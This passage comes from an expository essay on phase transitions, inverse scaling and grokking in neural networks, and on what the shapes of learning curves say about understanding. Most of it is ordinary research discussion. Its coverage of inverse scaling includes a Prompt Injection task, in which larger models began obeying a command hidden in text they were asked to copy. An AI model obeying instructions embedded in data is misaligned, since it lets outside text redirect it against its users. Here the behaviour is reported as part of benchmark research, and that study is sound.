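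*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes one reason for the difficulty. In this problem the typical solutions are isolated from one another, and the teacher can be distinguished from other solutions only by its error on new inputs, so a search has no indication that it is close to the teacher.

The physics of a student that trains with a lot of random noise shows how a learner gets stuck. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, explains that such a student settles where a quantity called the free energy is low. Up to a constant factor, it is

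free energy = *a* × (error) − *s*(*R*)

where *a* is the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level. The first term favours students that make few mistakes, and the second favours overlaps that many students share.

Perfect agreement with the teacher is always a local minimum of the free energy. When *a* is below 1.69, there is a lower minimum among poor students. Between 1.69 and 2.08, the perfect student has the lowest free energy, but the other minimum remains as a metastable state, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. A student that starts there can stay for a very long time, because it must pass through states of higher free energy to leave. According to the formula, the student's error is about 19 per cent when this minimum vanishes at 2.08.

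So a learner can jump later than the data would justify. If someone then took examples away, the student could also keep the correct rule below 1.69. This is hysteresis, one of the signs Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for in children.

### Hidden units that specialise

Unlike a perceptron, the committee machine has hidden units, so it can form new features. Each of its *K* hidden units is a perceptron, and the output is their majority vote. With little data, the best student gives all its hidden units the same weights, but with more data, each unit comes to match a particular unit in the teacher. Physicists call this change specialisation.

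Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, calculated when hidden units specialise. Their proofs rest on one unproven technical assumption. With two hidden units and weights drawn from a bell curve, specialisation is a continuous transition. It begins at about 2.04 examples per input, or roughly one per weight, and the error then falls quickly but without a jump.

With very many hidden units, the transition is first-order. The best possible error levels off at about 28 per cent until the student has 7.65 examples per weight, then drops abruptly. Far beyond that point, the error is roughly 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight, so 20 examples per weight would bring it to about 6 per cent.

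Aubin and colleagues' message-passing algorithm stays at 28 per cent unless the number of examples per weight grows at least in proportion to the number of hidden units. Someone who watched only this algorithm would see a plateau and might conclude that there was nothing more to learn from the data.

In one of their cases, a network with two hidden units and weights of ±1, the ideal learner and the algorithm have differently shaped error curves. The ideal learner's error drops straight to zero at about 1.54 examples per input. The algorithm begins to specialise at 1.58, without a jump, and its error then jumps to zero at 1.99.

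*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds a similar pattern for hidden units with a graded output, with a continuous transition for two units and a first-order one for three or more. Aubin and colleagues show that linear units never specialise, so the stages in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks must have another cause. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) extends the analysis to a broader class of models. It notes that simple linear regression can reach the unspecialised solution, so a network on that plateau has gained nothing from its hidden units.

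A transition can also leave the error on new inputs unchanged. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* reports such a transition among students that haven't specialised, where the error on the training examples jumps slightly upwards. The paper calls it a crucial question whether such theories apply to practical training.

### Attention and grokking

More recent theories apply the same methods to parts of modern networks. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, studied a single attention layer. Such a layer can attend by position, for instance always to the previous token, or by what the tokens contain. Their teacher mixes the two. They calculated the lowest loss that the student can reach on its training data, in the limit of very large inputs and proportionally many examples. The best student attends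 by position when it has little data, and by content once the amount of data passes a threshold. With enough data, it also does better than a linear model that can use only positions.

This result resembles the attention patterns that form during training, but it compares the best solutions for different amounts of data rather than following one network as it trains. It therefore can't show whether gradient descent would change a network from one pattern to the other quickly, slowly or at all.

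Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel made the most direct link between phase transitions and grokking in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They studied two-layer students with two kinds of teacher, a cubic polynomial and modular addition. They compare the network after the transition to a mixture of ice and water, in which two phases coexist, because some hidden units have taken on features of the teacher's rule while others remain much as they were.

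Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise the theory as a competition between a memorising state and a generalising state, which exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases. Training time seems to me the wrong variable, because the theory concerns networks that noisy training has already brought to equilibrium, where time no longer matters. The number of examples is also fixed in a normal grokking run, so the network never crosses a threshold in dataset size. The long delay would fit better if the memorising state were metastable, meaning that the generalising state is already more stable but the network takes a long time to reach it.

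Varma and colleagues did find a threshold in the amount of training data in their experiments on "ungrokking", where networks that had learned a general method lost it when they continued training on too few examples. This threshold is closer to what an equilibrium theory describes, although their explanation depends on the size of the weights and doesn't require a first-order transition.

### Whether the theory explains jumps in ability

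These models show that learning can have a real discontinuity, even when the learner is ideal and success is measured on a continuous scale. It is much less clear that the jumps in language models are of this kind.

A scaling curve has model size on its horizontal axis, whereas the theory's curves have the number of examples per weight, with model size taken to infinity. If the student and teacher grow together while the number of examples stays fixed, the number per weight falls and the student moves away from the transition. A language model that reads each text once is a closer match, because it sees more examples per weight as training goes on. Its training curve could in principle cross a threshold in data, though it is not an ideal learner and might cross late.

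Finite size matters too. The counting formula gives the average number of rivals that fit the data on either side of its threshold of 1.448:

| Weights | Rivals at 1.3 examples per weight | Rivals at 1.5 examples per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 12,000 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The number of rivals does not change dramatically between the two columns with 20 weights, but with 2,000 it falls from astronomically many to none. Nobody knows which number should take the place of *N* in a language model. Using the total number of weights, which is in the billions, would suggest very sharp transitions, but a particular skill may depend on only a few attention heads.

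The greatest difficulty in applying these models to real networks is that they assume a known teacher whose rule the student can represent exactly. Seung and colleagues also considered rules that the student can't reproduce, and found that the simpler approximations generally failed to predict the shape of the learning curve. No one can write down the network that "generated" English text, so researchers can't calculate the student's overlap with the teacher and have to choose a substitute for the order parameter.

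Anyone claiming that a network has undergone a phase transition should therefore identify the order parameter and the control variable. They should also show, through finite-size scaling, that the change becomes sharper in larger systems and that its location settles at a fixed value. For a first-order transition, there should be two distinct states near the threshold and some sign of metastability or hysteresis. One steep curve from one size of network meets none of these conditions. The two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found on addition look like two coexisting states. But the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with network size, and because size was their control variable, they could not separately test whether the change sharpened in larger networks.

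Hong and Hong claim to have found a phase transition in a language model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it one character at a time on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five random seeds, and sampled text from it during training. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, though the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

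Their main evidence is statistical. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and computed

dispersion = (variance of the counts) / (mean of the counts)

Rare, random events have a dispersion of 1. The dispersion for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the dispersion for incorrect words did the reverse. Hong and Hong interpret this as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured use of words.

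A much simpler explanation predicts the same swap. Suppose each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the rest. In a window of 21 words, the mean number of correct words is 21*p* and the variance is 21*p*(1 − *p*), so

dispersion of correct words = 1 − *p*

dispersion of incorrect words = *p*

As *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.95 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.9, even if there is no structure in how the model arranges its words. Hong and Hong also measured how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution, which describes rare random events, and that measure would change for the same reason. Since both statistics can follow from the share of correct words, they are not the independent evidence that Hong and Hong take them to be.

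The change isn't especially abrupt either. Hong and Hong place the discontinuity at epochs 230 to 250, but they also include epoch 350 in the transition and report that the correct vocabulary grew faster between epochs 250 and 400, a period covering a quarter of the 600-epoch run. They interpret the temporary increase in errors as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two states, as in a first-order transition. But a model that had begun to attempt longer words would also produce a greater variety of misspellings for a while.

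They tested one size of model on one text and left finite-size scaling for future work. They also cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues treat "phase transition" as a metaphor in deep learning, because training takes place far from equilibrium. In that looser sense, the term may suit the fairly quick shift they observed from fragments to short words. The experiment does not show that the shift would become a discontinuity in a larger model.

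## Tasks on which larger models do worse before they do better

On some tasks, larger language models score lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. On some of those tasks, the largest models do well again. So either scores don't simply reflect understanding, or understanding doesn't always grow with size. In the physicists' models, by contrast, more data never makes an ideal learner worse.

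### A contest for falling scores

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions, along with scores from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because an entrant could make larger models score worse simply by marking right answers wrong. On every winning task, people agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

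The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, partly because many tasks didn't demonstrate serious consequences outside the test. Entrants looked for tasks on which larger models score worse, so the winning entries don't show how common inverse scaling is.

| Task | What the model should do | Tempting mistake | Proposed cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
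| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a new word | Finish it the usual way | Memorised text |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, error included | Fix the error | Memorised text |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol | Use the normal meaning | Memorised text |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence containing a command | Obey the command | Memorised text |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | Reject it, as people often do | Imitation |
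| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds something | Choose the fact already given | Distractor task |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
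| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copy the latest answer | Misleading examples |

Memo Trap illustrates how memorised text can override an instruction. The prompt is an instruction to write a quotation ending in "heavy", followed by the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder" instead.

The Modus Tollens task is the example of models imitating bad patterns. For example, suppose that if John has a pet, he has a dog. John doesn't have a dog, so he doesn't have a pet. The argument is valid, but people often get this form of reasoning wrong, and a model trained on their writing may learn the same mistake. However, the correct answer to every question in this set is "yes", so a small model that always says "yes" would score 100 per cent without using any logic.

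A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. In one NeQA question, the model must pick what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guess, while larger ones connect beagles with dogs and wrongly choose "dog".

The Hindsight Neglect prompt is misleading because in its ten correctly solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The final question describes a bet with a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5, which David takes and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so David made the wrong decision, but a model that has learned the pattern in the examples will answer that he made the right one.

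The Prompt Injection task fits its category poorly. Loss on it fell as training compute increased to about 10²¹ operations, then rose. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had begun to follow the command hidden in the sentence. This would be a new skill that hurts performance on the task, and it has little to do with memorised text.

### Recovery in PaLM and GPT-4

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest model took about five times as much compute to train as any in the original contest. By their count, as model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

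They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives per cent accuracy on the ten tasks scored by accuracy. The last two columns use the same fixed example.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, one example | 540B, example with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
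| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
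| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

On four of the six U-shaped tasks, performance recovered only partly, and the largest model still did worse than the smallest. On NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs, only the largest model shows the upturn, and differences in success rates between random seeds can also produce a dip. The labels are also a little arbitrary. Wei and colleagues classify Prompt Injection as a task on which performance gets worse with scale, but the loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7.

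When the examples for each question were drawn at random from an official set, performance on all four tasks where larger models had still been doing worse became U-shaped or flat as model size increased. The choice of example could affect scores greatly. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4 per cent with the random examples and 0.2 per cent with the fixed one.

Adding reasoning to the fixed example raised the largest model's score on seven of the ten tasks and lowered it on three. Wei and colleagues say that reasoning made scores on Pattern Match Suppression rise with model size, but their results for the four models are 1.8, 87.1, 42.0 and 52.2 per cent.

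Hindsight Neglect also produced the best-known reversal. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 per cent with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots the result. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors, or whether the version OpenAI tested had received further training from human feedback, so size may not be the whole cause. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

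### How improving skills can lower a score

Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the U shape. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so they answer wrongly. Large models can ignore the distractor task and do the real one.

A made-up model makes this precise. Suppose a question has two options. Let *d* be the chance that a model engages with the distractor, and *t* the chance that it then overrides the distractor and answers correctly. If it doesn't engage, it guesses. Then

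accuracy = 0.5(1 − *d*) + *dt*

| Stage | Engages with distractor, *d* | Overrides it, *t* | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0 | 10% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 86% |

Accuracy falls by 40 points before it recovers, even though both skills only improve. The formula is equivalent to 0.5 + *d*(*t* − 0.5), so getting better at the distractor lowers accuracy when *t* is below one half and raises it when *t* is above it.

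We can't work out *d* and *t* from a score alone. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM got 29 per cent on NeQA. A model would get that score if it engaged with the distractor 42 per cent of the time and never overrode it, or if it always engaged with the distractor and overrode it 29 per cent of the time. Asking the same questions without the "not" would help to distinguish these cases, but Wei and colleagues didn't run that test, and they warn that the tasks might help as well as hinder each other.

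The formula also doesn't fit every winning task. The smallest PaLM scored 92.6 per cent on Resisting Correction and 71.5 per cent on Redefine, so it wasn't guessing. Perhaps it simply copied words from the prompt, and larger models' better knowledge of English disrupted that habit.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

The average score on a test can stay flat if scores are falling on some questions and rising on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that this happens before some apparent jumps. They gave six multiple-choice tests to 56 models and grouped the questions by difficulty. They used a version of the Brier score, −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the right option's share of the probability the model gives to all the options, so higher scores are better.

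As training compute increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out in the overall score until scores on easy questions began their second rise. Both groups then improved, and the overall score climbed steeply. Wu and Lo put this turning point at about 3 × 10²² training operations for MMLU.

The definition of difficulty weakens the result. A question counts as hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it, and those models also supply the early part of the curves. Suppose the smallest models give each of four options a probability of 0.25, and slightly larger ones develop arbitrary preferences. The probability of the correct answer rises to 0.45 on questions where the preference happens to be right, and falls to 0.05 on an equal number where it is wrong. Sorting by average score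 then puts the first group among the easy questions and the second among the hard ones. Scores move from −0.56 to −0.30 on the easy questions and to −0.90 on the hard ones, while the overall average barely changes, at −0.60. The early trends would diverge and cancel even though the models had learned nothing about the subject.

A preference for early letters may explain one of Wu and Lo's own examples. An easy MMLU question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The right answer is option A, and small models gave options A to D probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, which is the pattern such a preference would produce. Their example of a hard question asks where heat doesn't flow from and to. Small models gave the right answer a probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". That option may have acted as a distractor,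 but another wrong option also got 0.29.

Wu and Lo used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, then extended both curves and averaged them. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. But they had located the threshold by looking at the finished graph and chosen types of curve to suit the shapes they saw there, so forecasting would have been harder without results from the larger models. They also doubt that every ability that appears suddenly follows this pattern.

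### Falling scores within one model

A model can also get worse at a task as it trains. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They used ten of the prize-winning tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. Accuracy clearly fell during training on both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression, and fell faster in larger models. On three more tasks, it may have fallen only in the largest one or two models. The 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best at Resisting Correction before its score dropped.

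McKenzie and colleagues tracked Anthropic's models through training and found a striking drop in scores on Pattern Match Suppression at around one billion tokens in all but the smallest model, which dropped later. The formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, might be the cause, though Olsson and colleagues found that they form somewhat later, from about 2.5 billion tokens. Scores on Modus Tollens flipped several times during training at every model size. Because the correct answer is always "yes", a slight change in a model's preference between "yes" and "no" can flip the whole score.

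Longer reasoning can lower a model's score even when its weights stay the same. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one test, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or code, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length about prompts containing statistics.

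Gema and colleagues let DeepSeek R1 choose how long to reason, then compared its shorter and longer attempts at each question. On prompts with five distractions, accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as the attempts got longer. A model that has already gone wrong may write more, so the extra length could partly result from the error. R1 showed no such drop when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, but Claude Opus 4 declined whether the prompt set the amount or the model chose it.

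### Newer models and newer traps

Gema and colleagues also gave nine of the original prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, three reasoning models from 2025. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. All three models scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment varied the length of reasoning, not the size of the model, so it doesn't show whether performance on these tasks still falls as models get larger. It does show that these models could easily do several tasks that models much larger than the smallest versions of GPT-3 had failed.

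Researchers keep finding new cases of inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of question about images, including jigsaws and organic chemistry, on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models average 66.1 per cent and large ones 41.5. That gap is partly due to selection, because the study picked out problems on which small models did better.

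Whether performance improves or declines with capability can also depend on the metric. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models made better forecasts according to the Brier score. The same forecasts got worse as capability increased when scored by another standard rule, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole range of predicted values with the value that occurred. The paper attributes the decline to overconfidence and reports that the decline persists in the most advanced models tested.

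### Whether a dip means less understanding

Larger models may score worse on a task even when they are better at the skill it is meant to test. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do you expect all of the inverse scaling trends* argues that language models surely had a fairly good grasp of negation already, and that NeQA failed to bring it out. The PaLM results give this some support. With one example and no reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 per cent on NeQA and the 62-billion one only 32.7. When the example included reasoning, the smaller model stayed at about chance, with 52.7 per cent, but the larger one rose to 69.3. The larger model could therefore handle negation when prompted to work through the question, despite its lower score without reasoning. The worked example may have taught it a method, but the smaller model couldn't learn the same method from it.

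On the other hand, understanding a method includes knowing when it applies. A model that answers "dog" whether or not the question contains "not" has learned something about beagles, but it gives the same answer to two opposite questions. Similarly, a child who starts to say "goed" has learned a rule but not its exceptions. Someone relying on the medium-sized model in the toy example would get the wrong answer nine times out of ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. It seems odd to say that such a model understands the task better than a smaller one does, even if it is closer to doing the task properly.

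I think it matters how well the smallest models scored. On NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, they were close to chance, so there was little understanding to lose. On Resisting Correction, the smallest PaLM did as asked 92.6 per cent of the time and the next size up only 72.8, so the larger model was less reliable at something the smaller one could do. But a program that simply copies its input would score 100 per cent on this task. One could test whether the small model had understood the instruction by mixing requests for an exact copy with requests for a corrected one, since a model that always did the same thing would fail on one kind of request.

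## What the shape of a learning curve shows about understanding

A larger model can score worse than a smaller one on a test of negation and still be better at negation when prompted to reason. Scores and understanding can therefore change in opposite directions, and also at different speeds. People who argue about sudden learning often infer the speed of one change from that of another. For instance, they assume that a network that learns in small steps must come to understand things gradually.

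### Small steps and sharp effects

That assumption would apply equally to abilities that appear abruptly, because everything a network learns comes from small changes to its weights. The simplified switch-and-bulb network, for example, makes almost all of its improvement in the last few per cent of its training time. The steps are just as small in a run where nothing sudden happens, so their size can't distinguish the two kinds of run.

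Training happens in separate steps, so strictly speaking nothing in it is continuous. It is more useful to call growth in a quantity sudden when most of it happens in a small part of the run. By that definition, accuracy can grow suddenly while a circuit in the same network strengthens gradually.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This is good evidence that networks don't respond in proportion to small changes. But the finding compares two separate training runs, so it doesn't show how quickly either network learns. The two networks may also be equally capable, since models trained from different random seeds often get similar benchmark scores.

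### What a jump in the score is worth

Havlík describes grokking as a sudden change from memorising to understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes it as the gradual strengthening of a general mechanism, followed by the removal of parts the network no longer needs. They disagree mainly because Havlík looks at the network's answers to new questions, while Millière and Buckner look at the mechanism that produces those answers.

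Strict scoring or the removal of memorised answers can make a network's answers improve suddenly while the mechanism that produces them improves slowly. In a linear model, counting answers as correct once their error falls within a set tolerance is enough to produce a jump. Krakauer and colleagues give another example, a program that can't run until someone writes its last component. Its performance jumps when that component is added, even if the programmer wrote the others at a steady pace.

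A jump in the score is still some evidence of a sudden internal change, but how much depends on how often a gradual change would also produce one. Suppose an observer initially considers the two equally likely, and a sudden change produces a jump nine times in ten. If a gradual change does so six times in ten, seeing a jump raises the probability of a sudden change only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the observer instead uses a continuous measure and saves many more copies of the model, so that a gradual change produces a jump only one time in ten, seeing a jump raises the probability to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of measure and the number of saved copies matter more than the steepness of the curve.

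Even a well-measured jump in a test score may come from something other than the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner discuss an experiment by Kosinski (2023), in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can tell that a character holds a false belief. Ullman (2023) then made small changes to such stories that didn't alter the reasoning required, and the model did much worse. A steep rise in scores on the original stories could therefore have come from learning how such stories usually go. Millière and Buckner also point out that a language model might fail a test of something it can do. People often explain human errors this way, as lapses of memory or attention.

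### The half-formed method

In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the wave method grows for thousands of epochs before the network gets new questions right. One could call this partial understanding, or say that the network is only acquiring something it will need to understand.

Millière and Buckner set out three conditions, common in philosophy, for saying that a pattern of internal activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and it must be possible for it to misrepresent the thing. They illustrate the second condition with a pond. If someone throws in wooden letters that spell a word, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say the pond represents it.

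Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In deeper versions, researchers could change which moves the network predicted by altering its internal record of the board. Shallow versions did not use the record in this way.

The half-formed wave method meets the second condition, at least on the training questions. During circuit formation, deleting the key frequencies increasingly damages the network's answers to these questions, so the network must be relying on them. On new questions, though, the memorised part still determines the answer.

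Early in circuit formation, the waves would give wrong answers even if the experimenters deleted everything else, so they are better described as a precondition for understanding. Later, the waves would give right answers if nothing interfered with them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare a language model to an enormous committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. By the later stage, the addition network resembles a committee in which one member knows how to add but is outvoted. Whether the network as a whole understands addition at that point is a fair question, but its answers are still wrong.

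This can also happen in finished models. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can overwhelm this circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

One practical test of whether a network understands something is how much experimenters must do to get correct answers from it. If rewording the question is enough, it is reasonable to credit the model with some understanding. In the addition network, the experimenters had to know the key frequencies and delete the rest of the output. Correct answers obtained this way are stronger evidence about what one part of the network can do than about what the whole network understands.

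### Reading understanding off a smooth measure

If understanding comes in degrees, a smooth progress measure might simply record its growth. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn imagines three students of arithmetic. The first has memorised a long list of sums, the second can line up digits and carry, and the third can also derive that procedure from place value. Each understands more than the one before, so it is plausible that understanding comes in degrees.

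But a smooth measure doesn't settle how fast understanding grows, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and abrupt on another. Take the restricted loss, which measures how well the waves alone can answer. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73. Suppose, for simplicity, that the restricted loss fell evenly from there to zero. The probability of the right answer, calculated as e^(−loss), would then be:

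| Share of the fall completed | Restricted loss | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.73 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.36 | 9% |
| 75% | 1.18 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 62% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

When the loss has fallen halfway, an observer who measures understanding by loss would call it half complete, while one who measures it by the probability of the correct answer would call it about a tenth complete. Both measures are continuous, and both describe the same circuit. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that understanding grew steadily. Someone who claims it did also needs a reason to think that equal changes in the chosen measure are equal changes in understanding.

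### A principle in use or not in use

Another view is that understanding a subject means using a general principle, and that a network either does so or doesn't. Beckmann and Queloz call this principled understanding, the most demanding of the three forms they distinguish. In the first form, conceptual understanding, a network links different descriptions of one thing. For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The second form is a grasp of particular facts that connect such concepts, such as where the bridge is. In principled understanding, the network has a compact circuit that connects many facts under one rule.

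They count the modular addition circuit as principled understanding because it replaces a long list of sums with one procedure, the procedure rests on true facts about angles, and it works for sums the network has never seen. On this account, induction heads don't qualify, because they follow a general procedure for continuing repeated sequences but don't connect facts. So even if induction heads form abruptly, their formation doesn't give the network principled understanding.

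Freeborn also proposes asking, as a yes-or-no question, whether a network's internal organisation has changed from a patchwork, in which separate parts handle separate cases, to a single structure that covers the whole domain. He expects patchworks to be the normal result, because large networks can fit their data in many piecemeal ways and training tends to find these first. Once the network gets the training answers right, there is little pressure to reorganise. It does so only if something favours simpler solutions and the domain has a simple rule to find.

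This account helps explain why general methods often arrive late or never, but the change in the modular addition experiments is less clear-cut than it implies. Freeborn writes that without weight decay the network stays in the memorising state indefinitely, but Kumar and colleagues trained a network that generalised without it. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the memorised solution was already a noisy version of the wave method, so the general method had no separate patchwork to replace.

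It is also hard to say when a network starts using a principle. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined got about a third of sums right with only one of its circles, and 91 per cent with three. Each circle applies the same general rule to every pair of numbers. If using the rule at all counts as understanding, the network understands addition while still getting most sums wrong. If the network must also be reliable, someone has to decide how reliable, and the yes-or-no view then depends on a cutoff much like the ones testers use for scores.

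Zhao and colleagues support the view with a different kind of evidence. Their finished networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a skill and those that hadn't, which the researchers took to mean that a model either knows a concept or doesn't. But every network could have learned gradually and the groups could still end up far apart, so finding out how quickly each one learned requires the training curves of individual runs.

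### New abilities and new descriptions

Some researchers hold that no learning curve, steep or smooth, can settle whether understanding has emerged. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case. Only one, criticality, involves a rapid change, and that change must also produce a new organisation that allows a new description of the system. The others are growth in the number of parts, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on another. A model can learn an ability without any such reorganisation, but they wouldn't call that emergence.

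Havlík also calls it unfortunate to let the slope of a graph decide whether a property is emergent, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. In his view, their abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He thinks a detailed account of the mechanism wouldn't remove the emergence, and that the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it.

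The modular addition network does well by Krakauer and colleagues' standard, since a few waves describe what it does, and Nanda and colleagues could replace most of its neurons with simple formulas with little loss of performance. It is an awkward case for Havlík, who treats grokking as a prime example of emergence, because Nanda and colleagues explained the whole network's behaviour from its parts. For a simplified network, the theory of He and colleagues also predicts which wave will take over a neuron from its starting weights. Havlík could reply that researchers had to train a network before anyone knew what to look for. His claim is more convincing for large language models, for which no one has a comparable explanation.

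It is harder to say whether Othello-GPT understands the state of the board. Beckmann and Queloz think it does. It predicted legal moves even in games that began with an opening missing from its training data, and two research teams changed its moves by editing its internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are more doubtful. They consider the evidence that the network uses this representation weak, and they cite a study that found a large collection of separate rules of thumb instead of a compact model. The editing experiments seem to answer the first doubt well but not the second, because a network could use an accurate representation that it had pieced together from many narrow rules. Neither side's argument depends on how suddenly the ability appeared.

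Learners can also reach the same result at different speeds. Krakauer and colleagues describe research in which monkeys and people learned two sets of paired symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set was in force. People who heard a spoken explanation developed the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues see this as a sign of human understanding, and they may well be right. But the evidence for this is that the explanation made the difference, because an easier task could produce the same steep learning curve.

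### A word without a sharp boundary

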